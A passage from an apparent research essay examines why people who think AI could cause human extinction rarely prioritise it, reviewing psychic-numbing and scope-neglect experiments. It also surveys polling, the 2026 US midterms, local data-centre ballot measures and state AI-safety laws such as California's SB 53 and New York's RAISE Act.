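Opinion can also change when the question stays much the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. If the answers came only from the wording, concern would not have risen in one political camp and barely changed in the other. Liberals may partly be following their own side's politicians, but that would still be a change in opinion.

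### Telling a reasoned low priority from a failure to feel

Polls can't separate these explanations while they ask one group about probability and another about priorities. A better survey would ask the same people how likely they think extinction is in the next ten years, whether they would support a $100 tax on every household to reduce the risk, and whether they would donate $100 for the same purpose. Each explanation predicts a different set of answers:

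| Reason for low priority | Chance of extinction | Tax on everyone | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the work to others | Substantial | Yes | No |
| Honest doubt | Tiny | No | No |
| Failure to feel | Substantial | No | No |

The survey would also have to ask whether people think the money would do any good, because someone who thinks governments are useless would otherwise seem numb to the risk. Limited attention needs a separate test. If it explains the low priority, a brief, neutral mention of AI earlier in the survey should be enough to make people rank AI higher. If the cause is a lack of feeling, a reminder should do little, but a vivid story should make people rank AI higher even when their estimates of the probability stay the same.

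The closest evidence comes from the last of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which 4,800 Americans rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. They rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, as people who sincerely doubted those risks would. But they rated the impact of the two about the same, which doubt can't explain, because a person who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can still see that it would be far worse than biased software. Numbing would produce that result. The ten-point scale would also produce it to some extent, because anyone who gave mass job losses an 8 could rate the end of humanity at most two points higher.

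## Does fear grow with the size of the disaster?

The psychometric view and the numbing view differ on how fear changes as a death toll rises. A threat to eight billion people should be more frightening than a threat to eight million according to the psychometric view, but hardly more frightening, and possibly less, according to the numbing view.

The ratings behind the psychometric view can't show whether fear grows with the death toll, because the hazards they compare differ in many other ways. Nuclear power could kill more people at once than bicycles could, but it is also newer and harder for any one person to control. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* makes a more controlled comparison, between an event that kills 100 people at once and one that kills ten people a year for ten years. People react much more strongly to the first kind. After the terrorist attacks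 of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the extra driving led to more fatal crashes. Since both events in the comparison kill 100 people, people evidently dread deaths more when they happen together, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would dread 1,000 sudden deaths more than 100.

### One victim or millions

Compassion collapse is the version of numbing in which people feel less as the number of victims grows. Much of its fame comes from the experiment in which the letter about Rokia raised more money than the letter of statistics. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) objected that the letters differed in several ways, including that only Rokia's told a story and explained how the money would help.

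Hart and his co-authors wrote a fairer pair of appeals, identical except that one was about Rokia and the other about "girls across the East African country of Kenya", and showed them to 1,085 Americans. Some appeals came with a photograph of a child, some with a map and some with no picture. On average, participants said they would donate $7.89 if they won $50 in a draw. The number of victims did not reliably affect donations, feelings, willingness to volunteer or support for government aid.

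In their other experiment, 924 Americans read about one poor single mother, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or millions with one mother as an example. The number of mothers again made no reliable difference. Participants reported stronger feelings and more support for aid when the mothers lived in the United States rather than Kenya, though they didn't promise reliably more money.

Participants promised money they had not yet won, and people may behave differently with cash in hand. The experiments could also have missed a very small effect. Each had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.11, but an earlier meta-analysis had put the average advantage of an identified victim at only 0.05. An advantage that small would hardly matter to a charity, and it would not explain why people neglect the risk of a global catastrophe.

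Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues and also found no advantage for the identified victim. The difference between the appeals explained roughly 0% of the variation in people's answers (partial eta squared = 0.000), and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was about 0.3%. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* reports a replication of a 2011 experiment by Cameron and Payne, who had argued that people reduce their feelings for a group when they expect to be asked for help. Compassion did not collapse in the replication, which had more than 1,100 participants.

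The main evidence on the other side is *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues. It combined 41 studies, with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people, and found that people intended to help less, and did help less, as the number of victims grew. However, the number of victims had no significant effect on empathetic concern. People seem to have helped larger groups less because they expected helping to feel less rewarding and to achieve less. Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect, because striking results are easier to publish than null ones.

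There is some evidence that people help less as the number of victims grows, but little evidence that they feel less compassion. Compassion doesn't necessarily grow with the number either, as it would if every life counted equally. In experiments by Hart and colleagues, participants felt about the same for millions of girls as for one. Scope neglect predicts this, and so does the idea in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* that emotion works like an on/off switch. The equal donations are weaker evidence than the equal feelings, because a gift buys the same amount of food whether the appeal mentions one child or millions.

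### The refugee camps revisited

The evidence for the remaining version, diminishing sensitivity, is mixed. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two experiments by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain.

In both replications of the second experiment, about sending a water-purification plane to a refugee camp, people thought saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk, as expected. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.62 in one replication and 0.24 in the other, compared with 0.55 in the original.

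All three attempts to repeat the first experiment, about saving the same number of refugees in a small camp or a large one, produced the opposite result. Participants preferred to help in the larger camp, and the effects (0.06, 0.21 and 0.13) were about as large as the original (0.14). Ziano and colleagues call this "sensitization" and suggest that it may depend on how people make the comparison, among other things. Perhaps some participants took the larger camp as a sign of a worse emergency. A supposed law that reverses when researchers change the task is a poor basis for predicting how people would react to eight billion deaths.

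Brain research gives more support to numbing. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) reports weaker brain responses when more people in foreign countries were in danger or dead. But a weaker brain response does not necessarily mean a weaker feeling, and these victims were again strangers.

Scope neglect therefore has the most support of the three. Diminishing sensitivity holds in some tasks but not others, and compassion collapse has the least support.

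### Deaths in one's own town

*The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) reports nine experiments about dangers to the participants' own communities rather than to strangers. They are therefore the closest evidence on whether fear for oneself follows the same curve.

In the first four experiments, participants imagined an unknown deadly disease, a leak of poisonous fumes or an earthquake in their town. They read that it would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people there within a week, and rated from 0 to 10 how afraid they would be. Each person saw only one number. In the first experiment, with 83 Spanish students, average fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. Between 100 and 1,000 deaths, it fell by only 0.04 points. The other three experiments had the same pattern.

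Participants were no more afraid of 1,000 deaths than of 100, although they could tell the numbers apart. To test whether 100 and 1,000 both just seem like big numbers, the researchers asked some participants to rate the numbers without any context, and others to rate how upset they would be to lose 10, 100 or 1,000 euros. Both ratings rose clearly from 100 to 1,000, and losing 1,000 euros was 1.3 points more upsetting than losing 100. Participants also had room on the scale to express more fear, because the average for 100 deaths never exceeded 8.

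In the last experiment, 90 German students imagined the disease killing people in Germany, German tourists in Egypt, or Egyptians in Egypt. For people in Germany, fear rose by 0.53 standard deviations between 10 and 100 deaths, then stayed about level (a drop of 0.09). For the other two groups, the number of deaths made no significant difference to fear. Average fear was low when the victims were Egyptians (3.5), but when they were German tourists (5.0) it was close to the level for people in Germany (5.6).

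These experiments were small. The last had only about 30 people for each death toll, so on its own it can't rule out a rise of a full point between 100 and 1,000 deaths. Across the five differences that Galesic and Garcia-Retamero report in figures, the average change over that range, weighted by precision, is about −0.2 points, with a margin of error of roughly half a point. From 10 to 100 deaths, fear rose by between 1.2 and 1.8 points. Fear therefore seems to grow with the death toll at first and then stop growing.

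This partly reconciles the two views. Hazards could differ in how many people they kill at once and in how much people dread them, even if fear stopped growing at about 100 deaths. Numbing would then describe how people respond to higher death tolls.

### Why fear might stop at a hundred

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think fear levels off at about 100 deaths because a person's social circle has roughly that many people, counting the family, friends, colleagues and others they are regularly in contact with. For most of human history, people lived in small bands within local communities of 100 to 200. Someone who lost that whole group might have had to survive alone for days, so a strong fear of losing it would have been useful. Ten deaths would leave most of the circle alive, but 100 could wipe it out, so another 900 could do little further damage to it.

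To test this, they asked people how many deaths it would take to make them feel each of five levels of fear. The median answer for the highest level was 100 deaths in both experiments that included the question. In the second, 86 Americans also counted the people in their social circles, and the median was 77. Those with smaller circles gave a median of 40 deaths for the highest level, and those with larger circles gave 150. But across individuals, the correlation between circle size and the number of deaths given for the highest level was only 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance.

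That is weak support for the explanation. A simpler reading of the main result is that people who can't really say how many deaths would terrify them pick round numbers, and 100 is a natural place to stop. The median answers for the five levels of fear were 1, 5, 15, 50 and 100 deaths in one experiment and 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100 in the other.

The scenarios don't fit the explanation very well either. If an earthquake kills 1,000 people at random in a town of 100,000, someone with 100 friends and relatives there would expect to lose one of them. Their circle would be in real danger only if most of the dead knew each other. In the German experiment, 100 deaths in a country of about 80 million would be very unlikely to include anyone in a given student's circle.

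People also didn't seem to be working out their own chance of dying. In a town of 100,000, a resident's chance is one in 1,000 if the disaster kills 100 people and one in 100 if it kills 1,000. That tenfold increase had no visible effect on fear. Residents of small towns face a greater risk from the same death toll, but they weren't reliably more afraid. Insensitivity to numbers therefore extends beyond the deaths of strangers, and may even include the risk of one's own death.

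### Emotion in posts about Covid-19

In *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Dyer and Kolic (2020) analysed about 19 million posts from 12 countries, written between March and June 2020. They used software to measure the share of words in each post that fell into categories such as anxiety, anger and death. As daily Covid-19 deaths rose, emotional words became rarer, words about death became more common, and posts in English became more analytical.

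Dyer and Kolic took this as a sign of numbing. They also checked how often emotional words and words about death appeared together in a post. In most of the countries, they appeared together less often when daily deaths were high, as they would if people were discussing deaths with less feeling. But the pattern was weak in Argentina, India and Spain, and Dyer and Kolic say the evidence is not definitive. Counting words is also a crude way to measure feeling. For example, the software treated "positive" as an emotional word even when it referred to a test result.

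Habituation is the bigger problem. People's reactions to almost anything weaken with time. Emotional words peaked in the second half of March 2020, when the pandemic was news and many governments were introducing restrictions. Over the next few months, daily deaths rose in many countries while the shock wore off. Someone frightened in March might have been calmer in May even if the death rate had not changed.

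If high death tolls numb people, emotion should return when deaths fall, but if people have simply got used to the pandemic, it should stay low. In *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping*, Vargas, Maier and colleagues (2021) counted words such as "fear", "lonely" and "horrible" in about 120 million English posts from March 2020 to June 2021. These words became rarer even as American deaths soared at the end of 2020, which the researchers attribute to numbing. But they kept becoming rarer in the spring of 2021, when American deaths were falling, which is evidence against numbing as the main cause.

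It doesn't prove habituation, because vaccination had begun and people had good reason to feel better. Vargas and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to vaccination, and also suggest that people may have suppressed their feelings, come to see the situation differently or been resilient. A better test would compare places with high and low death rates in the same week of the pandemic, because people in both would have had the same time to get used to it.

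The studies offer firmer evidence that attention becomes less sensitive to additional deaths as the toll grows. Dyer and Kolic found that people paid more attention to their country's death rate as the toll rose, but each increase added less attention than the last. People kept noticing the deaths after their language had become less emotional.

### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

People's fear may stop growing as disasters get larger, even though they still judge the larger ones to be morally worse. Someone could be no more frightened by the end of humanity than by an earthquake and still think it incomparably worse. Schubert and colleagues tested this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that the last is the worst, so the question is whether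 the step from no catastrophe to 80% is worse than the step from 80% to 100%.

With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second 1.6 billion. By number of deaths, the first is worse. The second is worse only if extinction destroys something besides the people then alive, such as all the generations that would have followed. Parfit thought the second was much worse for that reason, and Schubert's team describe people who agree with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

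They put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Random groups saw different versions. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order:

| Version | Britain | United States | Students | People devoted to the cause |
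|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survival leads to a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The researchers conclude that, unless prompted, people think about the victims and neglect the future. The zebra version is the best evidence that people focus on the victims. People presumably feel less for individual zebras, so the loss of the species stands out more. The sterility version was meant to work the same way, and it did in Britain, but the difference among Americans was slightly too small to be reliable.

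The reminder is harder to interpret because participants read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after the larger one, which is close to Parfit's argument. Some may have realised that they had forgotten about the future, while others may have taken the reminder as a hint about how to answer. Even so, half the British participants and most of the Americans were not persuaded. Describing a wonderful future persuaded more people, but it also changed the question, because extinction would then destroy something much better than the present world.

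The answers without a prompt aren't good evidence of numbing, because a person who counts every life equally would give the same answer as a person whose feelings flatten out as deaths increase. Both would judge the first step to be worse. On the curve with an exponent of 0.3, the first step arouses about 875 times the feeling of a single death, and the second about 60 times.

People can take extinction seriously without finding it uniquely bad. In a separate survey by Schubert's team, 183 Americans strongly agreed, on average, that humanity needs to prevent it (6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also rated funding this work as more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care (5.4, where 4 meant equally important). Similarly, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 72% agreed that AI safety is "one of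 the most important issues in the world today" and 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

Participants who put preventing extinction ahead of hospitals didn't actually have to close any hospitals, which is probably why such high figures can coexist with a wide priority gap.

### From a thousand deaths to everyone

The largest death toll in the fear experiments was 1,000, and extinction would kill eight million times as many people. If fear stays level over that range, a warning about billions of deaths will frighten people about as much as one about a deadly disaster in their own town. That is a lot of fear, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people would feel less of it because the disaster was too big. People who accept that AI could soon kill everyone and still feel calm must have some other reason, such as thinking of it as fiction.

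Fear might also rise again as the death toll approaches human extinction. A disaster that kills 1,000 people leaves nearly everyone in a large town alive, so each participant could expect to survive it. Extinction would kill them, along with the children, friends and strangers who might otherwise live on after them. No experiment has measured fear of extinction while keeping everything else the same.

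Researchers could test whether fear grows with the size of a disaster by telling all participants that an AI-designed poison has a 1% chance of being released in the next ten years, and that they will certainly die if it is. One group would read that nobody else will die. The other three groups would read that the poison will also kill 100 people they know, everyone in their country or everyone on Earth, respectively. Since the participant's own risk is 1% in every version, any difference in fear between the groups must come from the other deaths.

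If people fear only for themselves, they should be equally afraid in all four groups. If the social-circle account is right, fear should rise when the 100 acquaintances are added and then stay level. If the psychometric view is right, fear should keep rising up to extinction. If fear is flat between 100 acquaintances and a whole country but jumps for the whole world, then people see extinction as a special kind of loss, at least when it includes them.

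The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. It should also have some participants compare two of the disasters side by side, because people might give both the highest rating even if they fear one more.

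## Does the gap weaken political demand for AI oversight?

Fear of an AI catastrophe might not increase with the death toll beyond 100 deaths, but it could still be strong enough to produce laws if people act on it. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI overseen, but far fewer choose a candidate for that reason, and legislators seeking re-election have to take that difference into account.

People express support for oversight when they tell a pollster they want it. That support becomes political demand when politicians can't safely ignore it, because voters will switch sides, donate or campaign over it. How much support becomes demand depends largely on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name or vote on.

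### How a large majority can lose

Suppose that 86% of a district's 300,000 voters want safety standards for AI and 14% oppose them. Only 1% of supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with 6% of opponents, perhaps because many opponents work for technology companies. The district's representative would lose 2,580 votes by opposing the standards and 2,520 by backing them. Although supporters outnumber opponents six to one, backing the standards would save the representative only 60 votes, and one large donation from an AI company could easily outweigh that.

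Research on American states suggests that majorities often don't get the policies they want. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, health care and education. States were more likely to adopt popular policies, but the law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. It matched more often on salient issues.

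In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), a study of how several countries regulate company takeovers, Pepper Culpepper argues that business lobbyists usually get their way when voters pay little attention, because the lobbyists know the subject and politicians defer to them. Their expertise counts for less once voters are paying attention. AI is a good candidate for quiet politics, since few legislators know how to test a model for dangerous abilities and the companies that build models do.

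However, politicians also respond to what voters might care about later. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that members of Congress try to anticipate which of their votes a future opponent could use against them. A senator who blocks AI safety standards may lose no support this year but a great deal later, if something goes wrong and a challenger puts the vote in an advertisement. If Arnold is right, public support for AI oversight can influence policy before voters actively demand it.

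### What people want when asked

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On average, people in each country agreed that AI requires regulation. Because agreeing is easy, the researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features to measure how much each one influenced people's choices.

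People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. Since one proposal in every pair must win, the average proposal wins half the time, so a 12-point gap means about 56% against 44%. Those figures understate the preference, because in some pairs both proposals had the same aim. If that was true of half the pairs, people chose safety about 62% of the time when the two aims competed directly, which is a clear preference, though more than a third of those choices still went to innovation.

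The preference for safety was much the same for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. It appeared in every country except China, where it was slightly too small to distinguish from chance. It did not vary with left-right ideology. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety than others. Legislators mostly come from that group, so a parliament could favour innovation more than its voters do, even if no company lobbied it.

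People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable put more weight on safety, and so did people who expected AI to affect them personally. The personal-societal gap may therefore weaken support for strict rules, since many people expect AI to transform society but not to affect them personally. But Lundgren and Tallberg couldn't randomly assign people to expect personal effects, and those who do may care more about safety because they have read more about AI. Occupation also didn't reliably influence whether people wanted AI regulated, which is odd if fear for one's own job is a major reason to want regulation.

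None of these proposals was about extinction. People who want safe AI at work and on the battlefield might not accept slower progress to prevent a catastrophe. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 came closer to testing this. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 86% of American adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed its development, and 91% considered guardrails important. But most respondents would expect AI companies to bear the burden of slower development. Support might be lower for standards that made respondents' own software more expensive.

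Majorities like these are not new, and they have not determined federal policy. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes a survey from May 2025 in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. In a Navigator Research poll in December 2025, supporters of more regulation outnumbered opponents by 48 points. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all.

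### Where AI ranks among other issues

Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found in January 2026 that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it was rising faster than any other. In June, AI was still a top-two issue for only 6% of the 3,008 registered voters Jain polled for the magazine The Argument.

Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two. Since 27% thought extinction likely in total, only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares approximate, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make a person hardly more likely to treat it as a political priority. Most of the 6% who did put AI in their top two did not think extinction likely, so they must have had other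 reasons.

AI became more prominent during the autumn campaign but did not overtake the usual issues. In Gallup's polling, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The Pew Research Center also found that the economy ranked first (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

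How far AI trailed other issues depends on the question voters were asked. After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres (the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models) a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. EconoTimes reports two October figures that fall in between, one from Gallup and one from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press helps to run.

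| Poll | Subject | What people said about it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | AI | It drove their vote | 1% |
| The Argument | AI | Among their top two issues | 6% |
| Gallup | Building data centres | Extremely important to their vote | 30% |
| AP-NORC | AI | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
| Cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks | AI and data centres | A crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

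As in the polls on causes of extinction, more people choose AI when they aren't limited to a few answers, but the same is true of other issues. In the AP-NORC survey, 85% named the economy, and in the poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, more people chose corruption, the cost of living and the war than chose AI. AI mattered to a large minority of voters, perhaps a majority, but was the deciding issue for almost none of them.

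In the largest survey of the election, about four voters in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves only about three in ten for all other issues combined. The Associated Press surveyed some 80,000 voters across all 50 states, so sampling error is not a serious concern.

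Even 1% of voters can matter in a close race. If 3,000 people in a district with 300,000 voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points. But few races are that close, and the voters who care most about AI don't all want the same thing.

### Three readings of the midterms

In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, written before the 2026 midterms, Curi (2026) called the elections the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Commentators disagreed about how much AI affected the result.

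Commentators disagreed about whether AI helped decide the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in Time, said that anger over data centres had helped fuel Democratic victories. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) described a revolt against the technology industry. But Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures, though the new Congress would decide what happened to AI. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Huddleston and Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, distinguished between AI's role in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions and the election's effect on policy.

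It helps to keep them separate because the evidence for each differs greatly in quality. AI clearly played a role in the campaign. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis showing that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline", and won. Graham had received $4.5 million in AI industry money. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that her defeat was the biggest general election loss for the industry's super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

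Its effect on voters' decisions is much harder to show. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were boosters. The significance of that result depends on how common boosters were among all House Republicans. If eight in ten were boosters, 15 members picked at random would include 13 or more of them about 40% of the time. If only six in ten were, the figure would be about 3%. Republicans in Congress favoured data centres much more than Democrats did, so almost any heavy Republican losses would have included many supporters of the industry.

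The record of campaign groups has the same weakness. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Tomorrow Together, a group that backs candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money. But such groups choose their races, and picking winners is easy in a landslide. With President Trump's approval at 36% in one AP-NORC poll, the Democrats could have won heavily even if AI had not been an issue. A better test would compare the swing to Democrats in districts with a planned data centre to the swing in otherwise similar districts without one.

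Polls that ask voters to choose from a list of issues may also understate AI's influence. A Pennsylvanian who blames a data centre for her electricity bill will probably tell a pollster that she voted on the cost of living. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue similarly in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI touched on issues that did determine votes, including the economy and anger about corruption. That is plausible, and it would make Cygnal's 1% a low estimate of AI's influence, but it wouldn't mean that more people voted to prevent a catastrophe.

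### Forty ballots out of 41

Voters were far more decisive when they could vote on data centres directly. Mills reports that opponents won 40 of the 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

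These results are compatible with AI driving 1% of votes, because a ballot measure doesn't ask anyone to rank issues. A Republican may have to give up her preferred policies on tax, abortion and immigration to vote for a congressional candidate who is tough on AI, but she can vote against a data centre without giving up any of them. Even if she ranks the issue 29th of 39, her vote counts as much as that of someone who ranks it first. The priority gap therefore weakens demand when people choose between candidates, but has much less effect when they vote on the issue by itself.

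Opponents of data centres probably chose many of the places that voted, since a town without a controversy has no reason to hold a vote. But national polls also show opposition. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 63% of voters did not want an AI data centre nearby and 13% supported one. Parks (2026), in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*, reported that opposition had risen among voters across the spectrum since January. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes.

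It is less clear what people were voting against. They raised concerns about electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, some described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI was doing than about a world that felt increasingly out of their control. A data centre may be the only part of AI that a town can refuse. If so, some of these votes expressed a general worry about AI, though the ballots don't show how many.

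Politicians seem to have noticed before the election. Mamo pointed out that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican who lost and a Democrat who won, both became more sceptical of data centres as it approached. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Arnold's theory predicts this kind of behaviour, because a governor has to worry about an issue that might decide votes, even if pollsters later find that it decided few.

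### Voting for oneself or for the country

Jain argues that the dangers of AI will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The opposition to data centres fits this argument well. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". In the CNBC poll, 55% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home. So at least 26% of them wanted AI development to continue and did not support a data centre nearby.

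Campaigns also presented AI as a local issue. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes an advertisement in which Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, reminded voters of the companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up". Her opponent, the incumbent, lost the election.

Most people expect AI to affect society more than it affects them, but this gap may not be a serious obstacle to oversight, because research on economic voting suggests that voters respond to more than their personal stakes. In *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet contrasted pocketbook voters, who punish the government when their own finances get worse, with sociotropic voters, who punish it when the national economy does. In surveys of American voters from the 1970s, opinions about the national economy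 predicted votes much better than changes in people's own finances did, and people who had just lost their jobs were not much more likely than others to vote against the party in power.

Kinder and Kiewiet warned that sociotropic voters needn't be altruists. Someone may watch the national economy because it is a better guide to the government's competence, or to her own future, than last year's pay rise. Gerald Kramer objected to their finding in 1983, arguing that personal finances mostly change for reasons unrelated to government, such as illness or retirement, so surveys will understate pocketbook voting. People who already like the president may also be more likely to say that the economy is doing well, which would inflate the apparent effect of national conditions.

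Research on other policies suggests a compromise, in which self-interest matters more when a policy has a large and obvious effect on a person. David Sears and colleagues found in 1980 that self-interest had little bearing on Americans' opinions about matters such as health insurance and unemployment. But Donald Green and Ann Elizabeth Gerken showed in 1989 that smokers were much more opposed than non-smokers to cigarette taxes and smoking restrictions. A data centre at the end of the road has a similarly large and obvious effect on the people who live there, but most of what people fear from AI does not.

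The 2026 election offers some support for the sociotropic view. The state of democracy is as diffuse a concern as any, but three voters in ten called it the most important issue. The question asked about issues "facing the country", which encourages people to think beyond themselves. Clear majorities of both Republicans and Democrats also told Pew that the future of democracy was very important to their vote. Voters can evidently give high priority to a danger they share with everyone.

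Voters may find it easier to support oversight once they can see the harm. Jain's poll found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Most voters work in neither, so they can't have been thinking only of their own jobs. They were apparently more willing to intervene where AI was already having an effect, even on other people.

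Sociotropic voting may not produce demand for protection against extinction. The voters Kinder and Kiewiet studied judged the government by inflation and unemployment that had already happened. Nobody can judge a government by a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to vote.

Voters can still support action against a danger before it happens. In November 1982 Californians voted by about 52% to 48% for a measure that called on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. No nuclear war had taken place, and the freeze would not have protected California more than anywhere else. But people had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and they could vote on the freeze separately from other issues. The measure only required the governor to write to the president and other officials, so the result is weak evidence of what voters would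 have given up for their safety.

### Laws that passed while few voters were watching

Two of the main American laws on catastrophic AI risk passed when AI ranked low with voters. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, followed in December, a month before Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th among issues for voters.

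A law can therefore pass even when the issue isn't a high priority for the public. A few determined legislators can be enough, especially when most of the public agrees with them and nobody will lose a seat for voting yes. After vetoing an earlier bill, Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. This evidence suggests that oversight is possible despite the priority gap, but that the initiative is left to specialists.

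It may also leave the details to them and to the companies. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and made it easier to hold them liable for disasters. Large technology companies lobbied against it, and SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. In New York, legislators approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act, but negotiations before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it cut the maximum to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Such results fit Culpepper's theory of quiet politics. There were other reasons too, since Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied to models because of their size, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous.

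Two laws from states under firm Democratic control are a small and favourable sample, and many bills fail without attracting attention. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Laws that few voters know about may also be easier to repeal, though there is some evidence against this. In July 2025, when AI was no more salient than it was six months later, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

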